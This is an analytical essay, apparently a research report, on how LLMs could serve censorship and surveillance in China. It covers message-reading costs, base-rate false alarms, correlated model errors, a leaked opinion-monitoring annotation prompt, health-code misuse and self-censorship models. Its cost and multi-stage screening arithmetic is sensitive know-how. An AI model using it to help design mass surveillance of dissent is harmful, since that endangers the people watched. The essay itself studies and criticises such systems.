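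LLMs do much worse when they have to guess a government's rules. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict where tweets had been censored, using English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 that had been unavailable in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. Small models trained on the data had F1 scores of about 93 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had not trained on these tweets, scored about 53 overall, with 80 for Turkey, 44 for Russia and 36 for France.

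The task was difficult partly because it required local knowledge. Many censored tweets in India mentioned "MSG", the name used there for a religious group under heavy official scrutiny. Without that background, the tweets looked like spam. Even the trained models misclassified 14 percent of the Indian and Russian samples, compared with 4 percent of the French ones, though they were also trained on far fewer Indian and Russian tweets.

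These results are little evidence of what a censor with an LLM could do today. Three of the five countries are democracies, and the German and French cases were mostly about hate speech and similar material. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and a real censorship office could write its rules into the instructions instead of asking the model to guess them. Yadav and colleagues found that a smaller version of GPT-4o was nearly perfect at the simpler task of sorting censored tweets into six broad types, such as political or religious. Sorting by topic is enough for much of what opinion monitors do.

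The Chinese companies studied by Ryan and colleagues still want people for the hard cases. They advertise for reviewers with "political acumen" and a strong sense of what is newsworthy, because the Communist Party's red lines change and reviewers have to anticipate which stories will become sensitive. Reviewers also report new slang and the software's mistakes to the engineers, which helps train the systems that may replace them. The advertisements show that firms were still hiring in 2025, but not whether they were hiring fewer people than before.

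Chinese commercial models, including DeepSeek's, also work poorly in Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian, because these languages have too few speakers to repay the investment. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, and some employers advertise for reviewers who read their languages. A state-funded national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is now developing models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and lists monitoring public opinion among its research priorities. Machine reading has therefore come later to the people the Chinese government watches most closely than to Mandarin speakers.

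### The leaked dataset

A leaked dataset shows how somebody in China has used an LLM to analyse public opinion. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. It holds about 133,000 items and takes up 300 gigabytes, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system*. China Media Project analysed a small part of it and found articles ranging from official announcements to sensational pieces by independent bloggers, mostly published between February and December 2024.

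Each article comes with the same instructions, which tell the model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management", analyse the whole article and assign it to one of 38 categories. The stated purpose is to filter information for opinion monitoring services. The model returns its answer in a standard data format that other software can use directly. When China Media Project gave Baidu's Ernie Bot the instructions and an article, the bot returned one of the listed categories in that format.

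Most of the 38 categories are ordinary, such as culture and sports. The instructions mark three as "highest priority": military matters, social developments and current political affairs. Social developments include emergencies, social problems and disputes over people's livelihoods, the kind of news that set off the anger over the brick kilns. Articles in this group covered a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses and advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. The only specific example in the list is Taiwan's political situation, which appears under current political affairs.

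The model sorts these articles by subject without checking whether they are accurate. It put articles about officials sentenced for corruption into both the social and the political category. The priority categories contained criticism, but also a report of goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers on their Himalayan border, which was part of a state media campaign. A client would learn from this output what people were publishing on sensitive subjects, but would still have to decide what to do about it.

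Nobody has established who made the dataset. China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu made it, and does not know whether a company drew up the categories or a regulator imposed them. Its exact purpose is also unclear. The instructions call the model a data annotator, so its answers may have been used to train a smaller and cheaper classifier, which would fit the finding by Yadav and colleagues that small trained models beat large untrained ones. Global Voices quotes Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that an LLM trained on such instructions would make state control of information much more efficient and fine-grained. That is a reasonable expectation, but the dataset does not show how many people the software replaced. It also consists of published articles, so it is not evidence that anyone uses LLMs to read private messages.

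### What it costs to read a billion messages

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a few characters long. Suppose a government uses AI to check one billion messages a day, and each takes 300 tokens, including brief instructions to the model. That makes 300 billion tokens a day. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, the government would pay $30,000 a day, or about $11 million a year.

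At ten seconds per message, reading each day's messages would take people about 2.8 million hours, or 347,000 eight-hour shifts. If each reader worked 22 days a month, the government would have to employ about 470,000 of them. At the pay that Ryan and colleagues found in job advertisements, the readers' wages would total $2.4 billion to $4.8 billion a year, at least 200 times the cost of using the model.

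One billion is also a low number for China, which had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, according to Law. Fifty billion messages a day would be closer to 50 for each user:

| | 1 billion messages a day | 50 billion messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| LLM, cost per year | $11 million | $550 million |
| Human readers needed instead | 470,000 | 24 million |
| Their wages per year | $2.4–4.8 billion | $120–240 billion |

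The price of $0.10 per million tokens is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. Long instructions, like those in the leaked dataset, might raise the total to 1,300 tokens a message, which would bring the cost of reading a billion messages a day to $130,000. At 300 tokens a message, the model stays cheaper than the lowest-paid human readers until the price passes about $22 per million tokens, 220 times the assumed figure. A government could also cut the bill by running a keyword filter or a small classifier first and sending only the doubtful messages to an LLM.

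Having people review the messages that the software flags costs more than the machine reading. If the model flags 1 percent of a billion messages a day and a reviewer spends a minute on each, the 10 million flagged messages require about 28,000 reviewers, whose wages total $400,000 to $800,000 a day. That is more than ten times the cost of the machine reading. If the model flags only one message in a thousand, the reviewers cost $40,000 to $80,000 a day, which is still more than the model. When machine reading is nearly free, the cost of the whole system depends on how many messages the model flags, rightly or wrongly.

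### Reading and the security budget

Even a very large saving on reading messages would be hard to see in China's total spending on stability maintenance, the government's term for preventing unrest. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, cites an estimate by Taiwan's Institute for National Defence and Security Research that this spending was 1,331.7 billion yuan ($198.5 billion) in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,189.9 billion yuan. Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has significantly cut the total, and expects the expense to continue because the system still needs human oversight.

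Simple arithmetic suggests that automating the reading of messages would not visibly cut the stability budget, most of which must go on other things. The highest of the older estimates is 50,000 internet police and 75,000 censors at private firms. At 6,000 yuan a month each, their wages would total 9 billion yuan a year, about 0.7 percent of the 2019 estimate of the budget. The workforce is probably larger now, and police officers earn more than junior censors, but even five times that sum would be under 4 percent. Companies pay much of it, and that part may not be in the state's total.

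AI saves the Chinese government little on what it already does, but it makes reading everyone's messages affordable. Paying people to read 50 billion messages a day would have cost between 60 and 120 percent of the entire stability budget, while an LLM could do it for about 0.3 percent. In Dragu and Lupu's model, making a small part of the cost of prevention free barely raises the amount of prevention. But reading takes up a small share of the budget now partly because reading everything was never affordable, so this result doesn't mean that cheap reading would change little.

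Human reviewers remain the weak point of censorship when many people speak up at once. Law expects censorship to come under most strain during unrest, when dissent surges and protesters invent forms of it that are new to the software, such as the blank sheets of paper that people held up to protest China's COVID-19 restrictions. A government can buy more machine reading within minutes but cannot find another 28,000 politically reliable reviewers as quickly, so it would have to let some messages through or let the software decide alone.

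## False alarms when dissent is rare

Software that screens messages or people usually gives each one a score, and officials must decide how high a score triggers a state response. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low threshold catches more opponents but also flags more harmless people (false positives). Raising it reduces those errors but lets more real opponents go undetected (false negatives). False positives anger the public and overload the police, while false negatives let opposition grow unseen. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to tighten control around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosen it after a backlash, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash". They also argue that better AI will never remove the dilemma.

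### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real opponents. It flags 99 percent of opponents and clears 99 percent of everyone else. On average, it flags 9.9 of the ten opponents, but it also flags 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000, so only about one flag in a thousand is right.

This happens because the base rate, the share of the population with the trait being searched for, is so low. The example has 100,000 harmless people for every opponent, so even a small error rate among the harmless produces far more flags than a near-perfect hit rate among opponents. At the same rates, China would have 14,000 opponents and 14 million people wrongly flagged. If an official needed an hour to clear each of those 14 million people, the work would keep about 80,000 officials busy for a month.

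A stricter threshold would flag fewer people but miss more opponents. It might, for instance, cut the false flags to 500 while catching only six of the ten opponents.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Computing power can't make dissent more common, but the figure of 99 percent is only an assumption, and a better system can reduce both kinds of error at once. If the system flagged only one harmless person in 100,000, about half the flags in the example would be right. A ruler would still have to pick a threshold, but the options would be much better.

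### Checking the flags again

A government also doesn't have to act on a single flag. It could run another check on everyone the system flagged, and then another on whoever remained. If each check is 99 percent accurate and its mistakes have nothing to do with the earlier ones, the false alarms nearly vanish:

| Independent checks passed | Opponents still flagged | Others still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
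|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

The extra checks wrongly clear almost no opponents. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of LLMs used to test computer systems for weaknesses, gives the general rule that when the errors of each stage are independent, the hit rates multiply and so do the false-positive rates. Here each check that flags a person multiplies the odds that they are an opponent by 99. The odds start at 1 to 99,999 and improve to about 1 to 1,000 after the first check, 1 to 10 after the second, and 10 to 1 after the third.

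Independence is hard to get, though. Imagine a history teacher who often writes to colleagues about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. One model flags the teacher because of those messages, and another model that reads the same messages has the same reason to do so. *Agentic Security* represents this with a number ρ (rho) between 0 and 1, which measures how often the later stage merely repeats the earlier one on cases that the earlier one got wrong. In the example, the number of false flags that survive a second check is

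10,000 × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × 0.01].

With ρ at 0, this gives the 100 false alarms in the table. With ρ at 0.1 it gives 1,090, and at 0.5 it gives 5,050. At 1, the second check removes none of them. According to *Agentic Security*, two differently worded prompts to the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs.

Models from different companies also share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If ρ were that high among false flags, a second check would leave about 7,700 of the 10,000. Forecasting may overstate the problem, since a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong together, but the typical correlation among human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models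 on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them, so better models may not make repeated checking more useful.

Voting among models has had mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the fifteen had the right answer, but voting did not always select it. Sorting texts into categories is closer to what a censor does. For that task, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that a majority vote across LLMs modestly raised agreement with human coders, by 0.07 on a scale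 where 1 means perfect agreement.

Repeating a labeling task is good at removing random errors. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) gave a model the same task in ten different wordings and took the majority answer, which made the labels very consistent. But if the model has a systematic bias, its labels will be consistently wrong. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates random errors, which better training or settings can reduce, from errors caused by ambiguity in the task itself, which are largely unavoidable. "Threat to the regime" is a very ambiguous category, so labeling a sarcastic remark about a local official ten times will not establish whether its author would ever join a protest.

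### A second check of a different kind

Repeated checks work much better when they use different evidence. During a small COVID-19 outbreak in Chengdu in November 2021, the authorities used phone signals to find anyone who had spent more than ten minutes in the same 800-by-800-metre square as an infected person during the previous two weeks. Li, Li and colleagues report in *Epidemic history investigation* that this flagged more than 450,000 people, of whom 27 were infected. That is about one in 17,000, far worse than in the imaginary example. The city could still sort them quickly because it required each person to stay at home and take two laboratory tests within three days. The location data and the tests had different sources of error, so few people wrongly flagged by the location data would also test positive.

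A similar design works in computer security. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), simple detectors reduced 422,509 events a day to 4,732 signals, and combining related signals left 85 alerts for an LLM to judge. Human analysts received 42 to 47 alerts a day, only two or three of them false. About half of the alerts they received were rare, severe signals that had skipped the LLM. The LLM cost less than a dollar a day. So software can search for rare events without giving its users too many false alarms, at least when attackers leave several kinds of technical trace and the designers know which events in their test data were attacks.

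A security service looking for future dissidents has neither advantage. It has no laboratory test for disloyalty, and it can't measure how many opponents it misses because it doesn't know who they are. It could combine messages with informers' reports and records of a person's contacts, movements and past. These sources would probably be more independent than two readings of the same text, but they still overlap. For example, the history teacher's friends may be other history teachers. The remaining independent check is to have an officer investigate, which is the expense the software was supposed to avoid.

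### When false alarms cost the ruler little

The damage from a false alarm depends on how the state acts on it. Wrongly deleting a post annoys one person, and many Chinese websites used the automatic filters that King and colleagues tested despite their frequent mistakes. Wrongly detaining someone is far more serious. A government could therefore set a low threshold for deletion and a high one for arrest, which would make the dilemma milder than it would be with a single threshold.

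Some rulers may also want the fear that false alarms create. Police in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, required residents to install an app that searched their phones for files on a police list of about 50,000 "violent and terrorist" items. According to Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023), the app searched 1.2 million phones over nine months in 2017 and 2018 and found matches on about 1,400 of them. Of the roughly 1,000 different files it matched, 57 percent were common religious materials, such as readings of the Quran, and about 9 percent contained violence. (Among the phones themselves, nearly 42 percent held violent or gruesome material.)

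The app only checked whether a file was identical to one on the list, so it rarely made a mistake in matching files. The police had decided that possessing a recording of the Quran was suspicious, so these flags were correct by their own standard, and they flagged only about one phone in 860. Whether a flag is a false positive depends on what the state counts as a threat, and if a government widens that definition far enough, threats are no longer rare. In a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, another part of Xinjiang, Human Rights Watch found that about 10 percent were detained because they or a relative had downloaded or shared such content.

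Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that false positives build up grievances and teach people that obedience does not keep them safe. Anastasopoulos told Gultasli, in *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, that a system might find 100 real threats while flagging 100,000 other people, some of whom then become threats because of how the state treats them. Even if only one in a thousand of the 10,000 people wrongly flagged in the first example turned against the government, the number of opponents would double.

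False alarms create new grievances only if people find out about them. Someone who never learns that an official read and dismissed their messages has no new grievance. People who do find out may become more cautious instead of rebellious, and Anastasopoulos and Lian do not measure how often each happens. The effect also depends on who is falsely flagged. Ong's *The CCP After the Zero-Covid Fail* (2023) describes two systems of repression in China, a highly coercive one in Xinjiang and one that relies on trust everywhere else. Mass false alarms among Uyghurs, a minority the state already treats as suspect, threaten that trust much less than mass false alarms in Shanghai would.

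Another way around the base rate is to watch people already under suspicion. Suppose police have a list of 1,000 people, of whom 100 are organising against the government. The same 99-percent system flags 99 organisers and nine others, so about 92 percent of the flags are right. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify known individuals and help officials sort leads. They say it is weak at picking out dangerous strangers from millions of ordinary people.

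Much political policing starts with a lead, which makes false alarms less of a problem. For example, police can narrow their search to the few thousand people who attended a protest without predicting who is a dissident. But monitoring known suspects cannot find people who have never done anything noticeable, so it leaves a government exposed to sudden protests by newcomers.

### Health codes in Henan

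Anastasopoulos and Lian's main real-world case is the health code, a phone app that Chinese cities used during the pandemic. It gave each user a green, yellow or red code, and anyone without a green one could be barred from public places or quarantined. Some of its errors were ordinary false positives. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite a March 2020 Chinese news report about people who had to quarantine because their phone company got their location wrong.

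The best-known health code scandal involved deliberate misuse rather than a false alarm. In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Customers planned to protest in June in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and found that their health codes had turned red. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that an official investigation counted 1,317 affected customers, 446 of whom were already in the city. Two city officials had ordered the change "without authorization" and had three others carry it out. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that one of the two lost his posts and the other was demoted.

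Anastasopoulos described this to Gultasli as an example of false positives. The article he wrote with Lian more carefully calls it political manipulation that the system's opacity made possible. That seems right, because officials had a list of customers and turned their codes red. The software worked as instructed, so better accuracy would not have helped the customers. If anything, the case shows how precisely a local government can stop particular people from travelling when it already knows who they are.

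The Henan case also shows how such a tool can embarrass the government. Complaints spread online, and within two days the financial magazine Caixin ran a critical opinion piece, *Red Flag in Henan's Bogus Red Health Codes* (2022). Some customers' codes turned green again on the day of heavy press coverage.

### The White Paper protests and the end of zero-Covid

In late November 2022, an apartment fire in Urumqi killed at least 10 people. According to ChinaFile's *China in Protest*, the news spread quickly online, with lockdown restrictions as a possible cause of the deaths, and crowds gathered in cities across the country. Thornton (2023), in *The A4 Movement*, counts protests in 21 provinces and on more than 200 campuses. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained nothing for a censor to classify. On December 7, the government dropped most of its pandemic controls. Anastasopoulos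 and Lian treat this reversal as the clearest example of threshold whiplash, in which rigid digital control produces the unrest it was meant to prevent.

Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, gives other causes more weight. The Omicron variant was spreading despite the controls, manufacturing had been shrinking since August, and local governments were running short of money. Public health spending rose nearly 18 percent in 2022. The leadership had already begun to relax the rules on November 10, soon after a Communist Party congress that it had not wanted an outbreak to spoil. Pei thinks the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. On November 27 a commentary in the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, promised to maintain zero-Covid "unswervingly", but the next day's commentary did not mention the policy. Pei infers that Xi Jinping changed course at an emergency meeting in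 between.

On this evidence, the reversal mostly reflected a failure of policy. The protesters objected to the lockdowns themselves, and a perfectly accurate health code would have enforced the same lockdowns. The threshold that the government raised in December was for disease control. At the same time, as Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge, the government treated political suspects more harshly, and police detained or pressured some of the protesters. Better support for their theory would be a security service that stopped screening for dissidents because it had flagged too many innocent people. The health code does support their more general point that people living under a rigid automated system can build up grievances that its operators miss or ignore.

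### The panopticon bluff

Even with so many errors, these systems might still work by reputation. Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison, the panopticon, let one guard see any inmate at any time, so that all of them would behave as if watched. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments get the same effect by making AI seem all-seeing, which leads people to censor themselves well beyond what the state can monitor. This "panopticon bluff" would let a ruler get some of the benefits of full control without paying for it, much as a ruler in Gehlbach and colleagues' model can rely on threats that are seldom carried out.

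Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people become less willing to defer to an algorithm after watching it err. This is thin support, because that research concerns whether people choose to rely on an algorithm, and nobody in Zhengzhou could choose to ignore a red code. The kind of error should matter too. Others may feel braver if a known dissident slips past the cameras, but if the system punishes someone harmless, they learn that it is dangerous as well as unreliable.

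The red codes did not frighten the Henan customers into silence. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that some of them found their codes red again three weeks after the officials were punished, and that many got them changed back simply by calling a city hotline. That July a protest over the frozen accounts went ahead and ended in violence. But these people had lost access to their savings, which gave them an unusually strong reason to take risks, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people with milder complaints would react.

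Visible surveillance may gradually make protest more likely. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) suggest that people who repeatedly encounter censorship and monitoring lose confidence in the institutions responsible, and they cite research in which people with less trust were more likely to protest. They present this as a possibility and do not measure how much surveillance reduces trust.

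Surveillance is sometimes more effective than people think. After the White Paper protests, Chinese police traced participants with facial recognition and with small boxes that imitate phone masts to record every passing phone. Deccan Herald's *How China's Police Used Phones and Faces to Track Protesters*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes a protester named Zhang who knew about the cameras but underestimated the phone trackers. The police concentrated on organisers and the most outspoken protesters, and often let followers and onlookers go with a stern threat.

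## Self-censorship and the loss of information

In August 1968 Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Communist leader of Romania, denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia to tens of thousands of cheering people in Bucharest's Palace Square. In December 1989 he spoke there again, to a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled. People jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead. Gehlbach and colleagues begin their 2024 paper with this episode because Ceaușescu, who ran a very repressive state, apparently had no idea how unpopular he was.

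Ceaușescu's ignorance is an example of the dictator's dilemma, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe named in 1998. Wintrobe concluded that rulers have more reason to feel insecure as they grow more powerful. Besides keeping quiet, some frightened people praise a government they dislike, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. It misleads opponents as well as rulers. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argued in 1994 that East Germans commonly understood how widespread discontent was only after crowds turned out to protest.

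### When a ruler can trust the cheering

Gehlbach and colleagues' 2024 model, discussed earlier for its account of elections, shows when this ignorance is dangerous. Neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the public likes the ruler. The public always cheers a popular ruler and cheers an unpopular one with probability q, which is higher in more repressive states because more people hide their views. The ruler hears the public's response, then decides whether to mobilise the security forces, which always defeats a challenge but which the ruler would rather avoid. The opposition then decides whether to challenge, and it wins only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised.

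If the crowd jeers, everyone knows that the ruler is unpopular, and the ruler mobilises. Cheering is harder to interpret. If p is the chance beforehand that the ruler is popular, the chance after cheering is

p / [p + (1 − p)q].

Suppose that p is 0.4 and that the opposition holds back only if it is at least 70 percent sure that the ruler is popular. Staying in power is worth 1 to the ruler, minus the cost of any mobilisation. Three illustrative states then turn out very differently:

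| | Mild | Moderate | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that crowds cheer an unpopular ruler (q) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Cost of mobilising | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance that a ruler who hears cheering is popular | 77% | 57% | 43% |
| Ruler's response to cheering | Does nothing | Does nothing | Mobilises |
| Opposition's response | Holds back | Challenges | Holds back |
| Overall chance that the ruler falls | 0% | 30% | 0% |
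| Ruler's average payoff | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

In the mild state, cheering is sincere often enough to discourage the opposition. In the moderate state, the ruler would rather rely on a 57 percent chance of being popular than lose 0.6 in payoff by mobilising, while the opposition thinks a 43 percent chance of success is worth taking. Ceaușescu took the same gamble as this ruler and lost. In the harsh state, the ruler learns almost nothing from cheering, which raises the chance that the ruler is popular only from 40 to 43 percent. But using force reduces the ruler's payoff only slightly there, so the ruler mobilises whatever the crowd does.

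Very repressive governments therefore use force by default, partly because they cannot tell when they need it. With these numbers, a harsh ruler wastes some money this way but is never at risk of losing power. A ruler is in danger when people are frightened enough to lie but force is still expensive. If AI makes force cheaper, a ruler may accept not knowing what people think in exchange for control.

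### Who goes quiet

The chance of insincere cheering depends on millions of separate decisions about whether to speak. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models these decisions. Each person has a desired level of dissent, d, between 0 and 1, and a boldness, b, which measures how much they dislike holding back. The authority tolerates dissent up to a level t. It notices dissent of strength a with probability v + (1 − v)a, where v is the level of surveillance, so it is more likely to notice stronger dissent.

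What people do depends on how the authority punishes. Under uniform punishment, every offence above the tolerated level carries the same penalty, s. A person then speaks out fully if

b(d − t) > s[v + (1 − v)d],

meaning that the relief of not holding back outweighs the expected penalty. Otherwise they express only what the authority tolerates. Take b = 2, t = 0.1, s = 1 and v = 0.2. For a mild critic with d = 0.2, the left side is 0.2 and the right side 0.36, so they go quiet. For an angrier person with d = 0.5, the figures are 0.8 and 0.6, so they speak.

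Under proportional punishment, the penalty grows with the offence, and people do the opposite. Small complaints carry little risk, so mild critics say what they think. Angry people tone their dissent down until the next bit of frankness is no longer worth the added risk. The table compares a uniform penalty of 1 with a proportional penalty of 3 times the amount by which the offence exceeds the tolerated level, for people with the same boldness:

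| Surveillance (v) | Uniform punishment | Proportional punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Only people above 0.33 speak out | Nobody goes beyond 0.34 |
| 0.6 | Only people above 0.50 speak out | Nobody goes beyond 0.13 |
| 1.0 | Only people above 0.60 speak out | Nobody goes beyond the tolerated 0.10 |

Both uniform and proportional punishment distort what the ruler sees. Uniform punishment silences the mildly unhappy and leaves only the most determined opponents visible. Proportional punishment allows plenty of mild complaints, but the ruler cannot tell who is mildly annoyed and who is furious but careful. Daymude and colleagues think China and Russia punish in proportion. They cite China's "lying flat" meme of 2021, which expressed weariness with a culture of overwork, mostly online, as the kind of low-risk complaint that survives. A censor who counted such posts would learn that many people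 were tired, but not how many wanted a different government.

Real episodes fit the general direction of the model's predictions. After the press revealed the US government's PRISM surveillance programme in June 2013, traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics dropped at once, although the penalty for reading them had not changed. After Hong Kong's national security law, Twitter users there deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and avoided politics.

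Self-censorship can also change what people say about censorship. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a small study of Chinese social media users, people who thought self-censorship was necessary tended to adjust their own behaviour instead of questioning the system, and were more likely to support it. Some may have come to accept it, while others may have been hiding their real views from the researchers. The survey provides no way to distinguish the two groups.

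Daymude and colleagues prove that an authority can silence any population by tolerating no dissent, seeing everything and threatening penalties so severe that it never has to carry them out. Since no real government knows everyone's boldness or could impose such a policy overnight, they also simulate an authority that starts with a moderate policy and keeps small random changes that lower its costs. In one run with 100,000 people, it first raised its tolerance until it allowed all dissent, because punishing most of the population would have cost too much. It then tightened its rules a little at a time, and the angriest people spoke a little less frankly after each step, until they had given up a great deal of their frankness. Whether and how fast this happens depends heavily on how much punishment people are willing to bear early on, because their willingness to bear it can deter the authority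 from going further.

In this model, dissent and punishment make the authority worse off but surveillance does not, which is close to the situation cheap machine reading would create. The model also leaves out the harm to the authority when people stop telling it the truth. A forecast based on the model of how far a ruler will go has to include that harm, which could be fatal for a ruler in the moderate state described above.

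### Yang's experiment

In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that machine learning would end dictatorships' old inability to make good use of all the information they gather. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace disagreed. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) explains that officials distort politically important data to protect their careers, and that an algorithm trained on bad data will produce bad answers. Both sides argued largely from theory until the political scientist Eddie Yang ran an experiment.

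Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* argues that people under repression withhold the posts that a censorship system needs as training examples, so more repression makes the system worse. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem. Purdue University, where Yang teaches, listed the paper in 2025 as forthcoming in the *American Journal of Political Science*. Yang titled a 2023 version "Digital Dictator's Dilemma," a phrase that, according to *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, analysts around 2010 used for a ruler's choice between the economic benefits of new communication technology and its political risks.

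Yang began with 10 million Weibo posts. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, they date from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it, so Yang could treat them as fairly frank. He then scored every post with a Chinese social media company's own political sensitivity model. The scores showed which posts a censor would want to remove, and therefore which ones cautious users would have disguised or never written.

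Yang then simulated different levels of repression by varying how much sensitive material was missing from the training data. Censorship accuracy fell as repression rose, and fell further in a simulated crisis, when people stop hiding their views and the system must classify speech that was rare in its training data. Adding more posts from the same censored source barely helped. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear from the abstract whether a real censor would notice a small decline or a collapse.

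Yang's experiment has other limits. People who posted on Weibo in early 2020 had lived with censorship for years, so even these posts understate what they thought. The experiment also measures accuracy against one company's model, which makes mistakes. It still isolates the mechanism well, because it keeps the posts and the standard the same and changes only the missing material.

Yang's main finding is about censorship, specifically whether a system can recognise sensitive posts. Farrell and Pluralistic also apply it to the ruler's knowledge of public opinion, which is a different problem. A government might train software that recognises every kind of dissent and still not know how common dissent is, because people are not writing it down.

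### Training data from freer countries

Yang found that the model's accuracy improved significantly when he added posts that Chinese-language users had written on Twitter, where the Chinese government could not delete them. The model was still less accurate than it was with complete, uncensored data. Farrell points out that Chinese speakers on Twitter do not talk exactly as people in China would if nobody censored them.

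*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) concludes more broadly that data flow both ways between free and unfree countries. Propaganda and censorship can therefore shape AI built in democracies, and open discussion in democracies can supply repressive AI with examples it cannot get at home. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) adds that better algorithms, more computing power or more data will not be enough on their own to solve the problem. This fits the Weibo result, in which more of the same data did not help, but is harder to reconcile with the Twitter result, in which a different kind of data did help.

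Law doubts that foreign data can close the gap, because political talk inside China relies on puns, homophones and references that rarely appear on Western platforms. Foreign workers hired to write sensitive examples would not know them either. Law therefore advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly and avoid wordplay, so that they do not give censors examples of coded speech. This might slow censors down, but plain criticism is also useful training data, and ordinary Twitter posts improved Yang's model.

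### Do large language models solve the problem?

An LLM trained on text from around the world has already learned much of what Yang had to add by hand. Its training data includes uncensored discussions of Chinese politics, and it needs no retraining when a new topic comes up. This considerably weakens the censorship half of Yang's argument.

Cheap AI analysis also makes coded language more likely to be detected. A pun can bring thousands of people together only if they understand it, and many of them learn its meaning from replies, explanations and jokes that software can also read. A trained classifier picks up only an odd phrase, but an LLM that processes the whole thread has a fair chance of inferring that a harmless word now refers to Xi Jinping. A code shared by only five friends is much safer, but it can't reach the public.

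Content analysis with LLMs still requires local knowledge. A model without it can mistake political speech for spam, as happened with the "MSG" tweets from India. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, as Yang notes, so an LLM's Chinese training text comes largely from an internet that the government has already censored.

Censorship can also make AI models less useful for analysis. Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek refused to analyse some Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. If a government used a model like this for surveillance, the model's restrictions could cause it to miss information on the subjects that matter most. This seems easy to avoid, though. According to Jennifer Pan, some of the censorship is in the public app rather than the model, and a security ministry does not have to use the version required for everyone else.

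Recent evidence about working systems is thinner. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) studied an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and how keyword evasion affects it. The system's decisions differed notably from those of human-led censorship. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. No one has publicly repeated Yang's crisis experiment with a current LLM, which would be the most direct test.

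The most likely remaining weakness is delay. An official with an LLM could have written a rule against blank sheets of paper in a minute, but somebody first had to notice the November 2022 protests, decide that the paper was political and risk giving the order. Carrozza and colleagues point out that anger at the lockdowns had grown for months before the protests, despite heavy censorship and surveillance. The government could have known about that anger without better software.

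### Listening to private messages

Better content analysis cannot recover opinions that people never write down. Governments have long tried to learn these opinions through petition systems and opinion polls whose results only officials see. Pluralistic argues that these methods capture only a small part of the public mood. Another approach is China's practice of leaving much criticism online, which *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) treats as a solution to the dilemma. This works only as long as people believe that criticism is safe.

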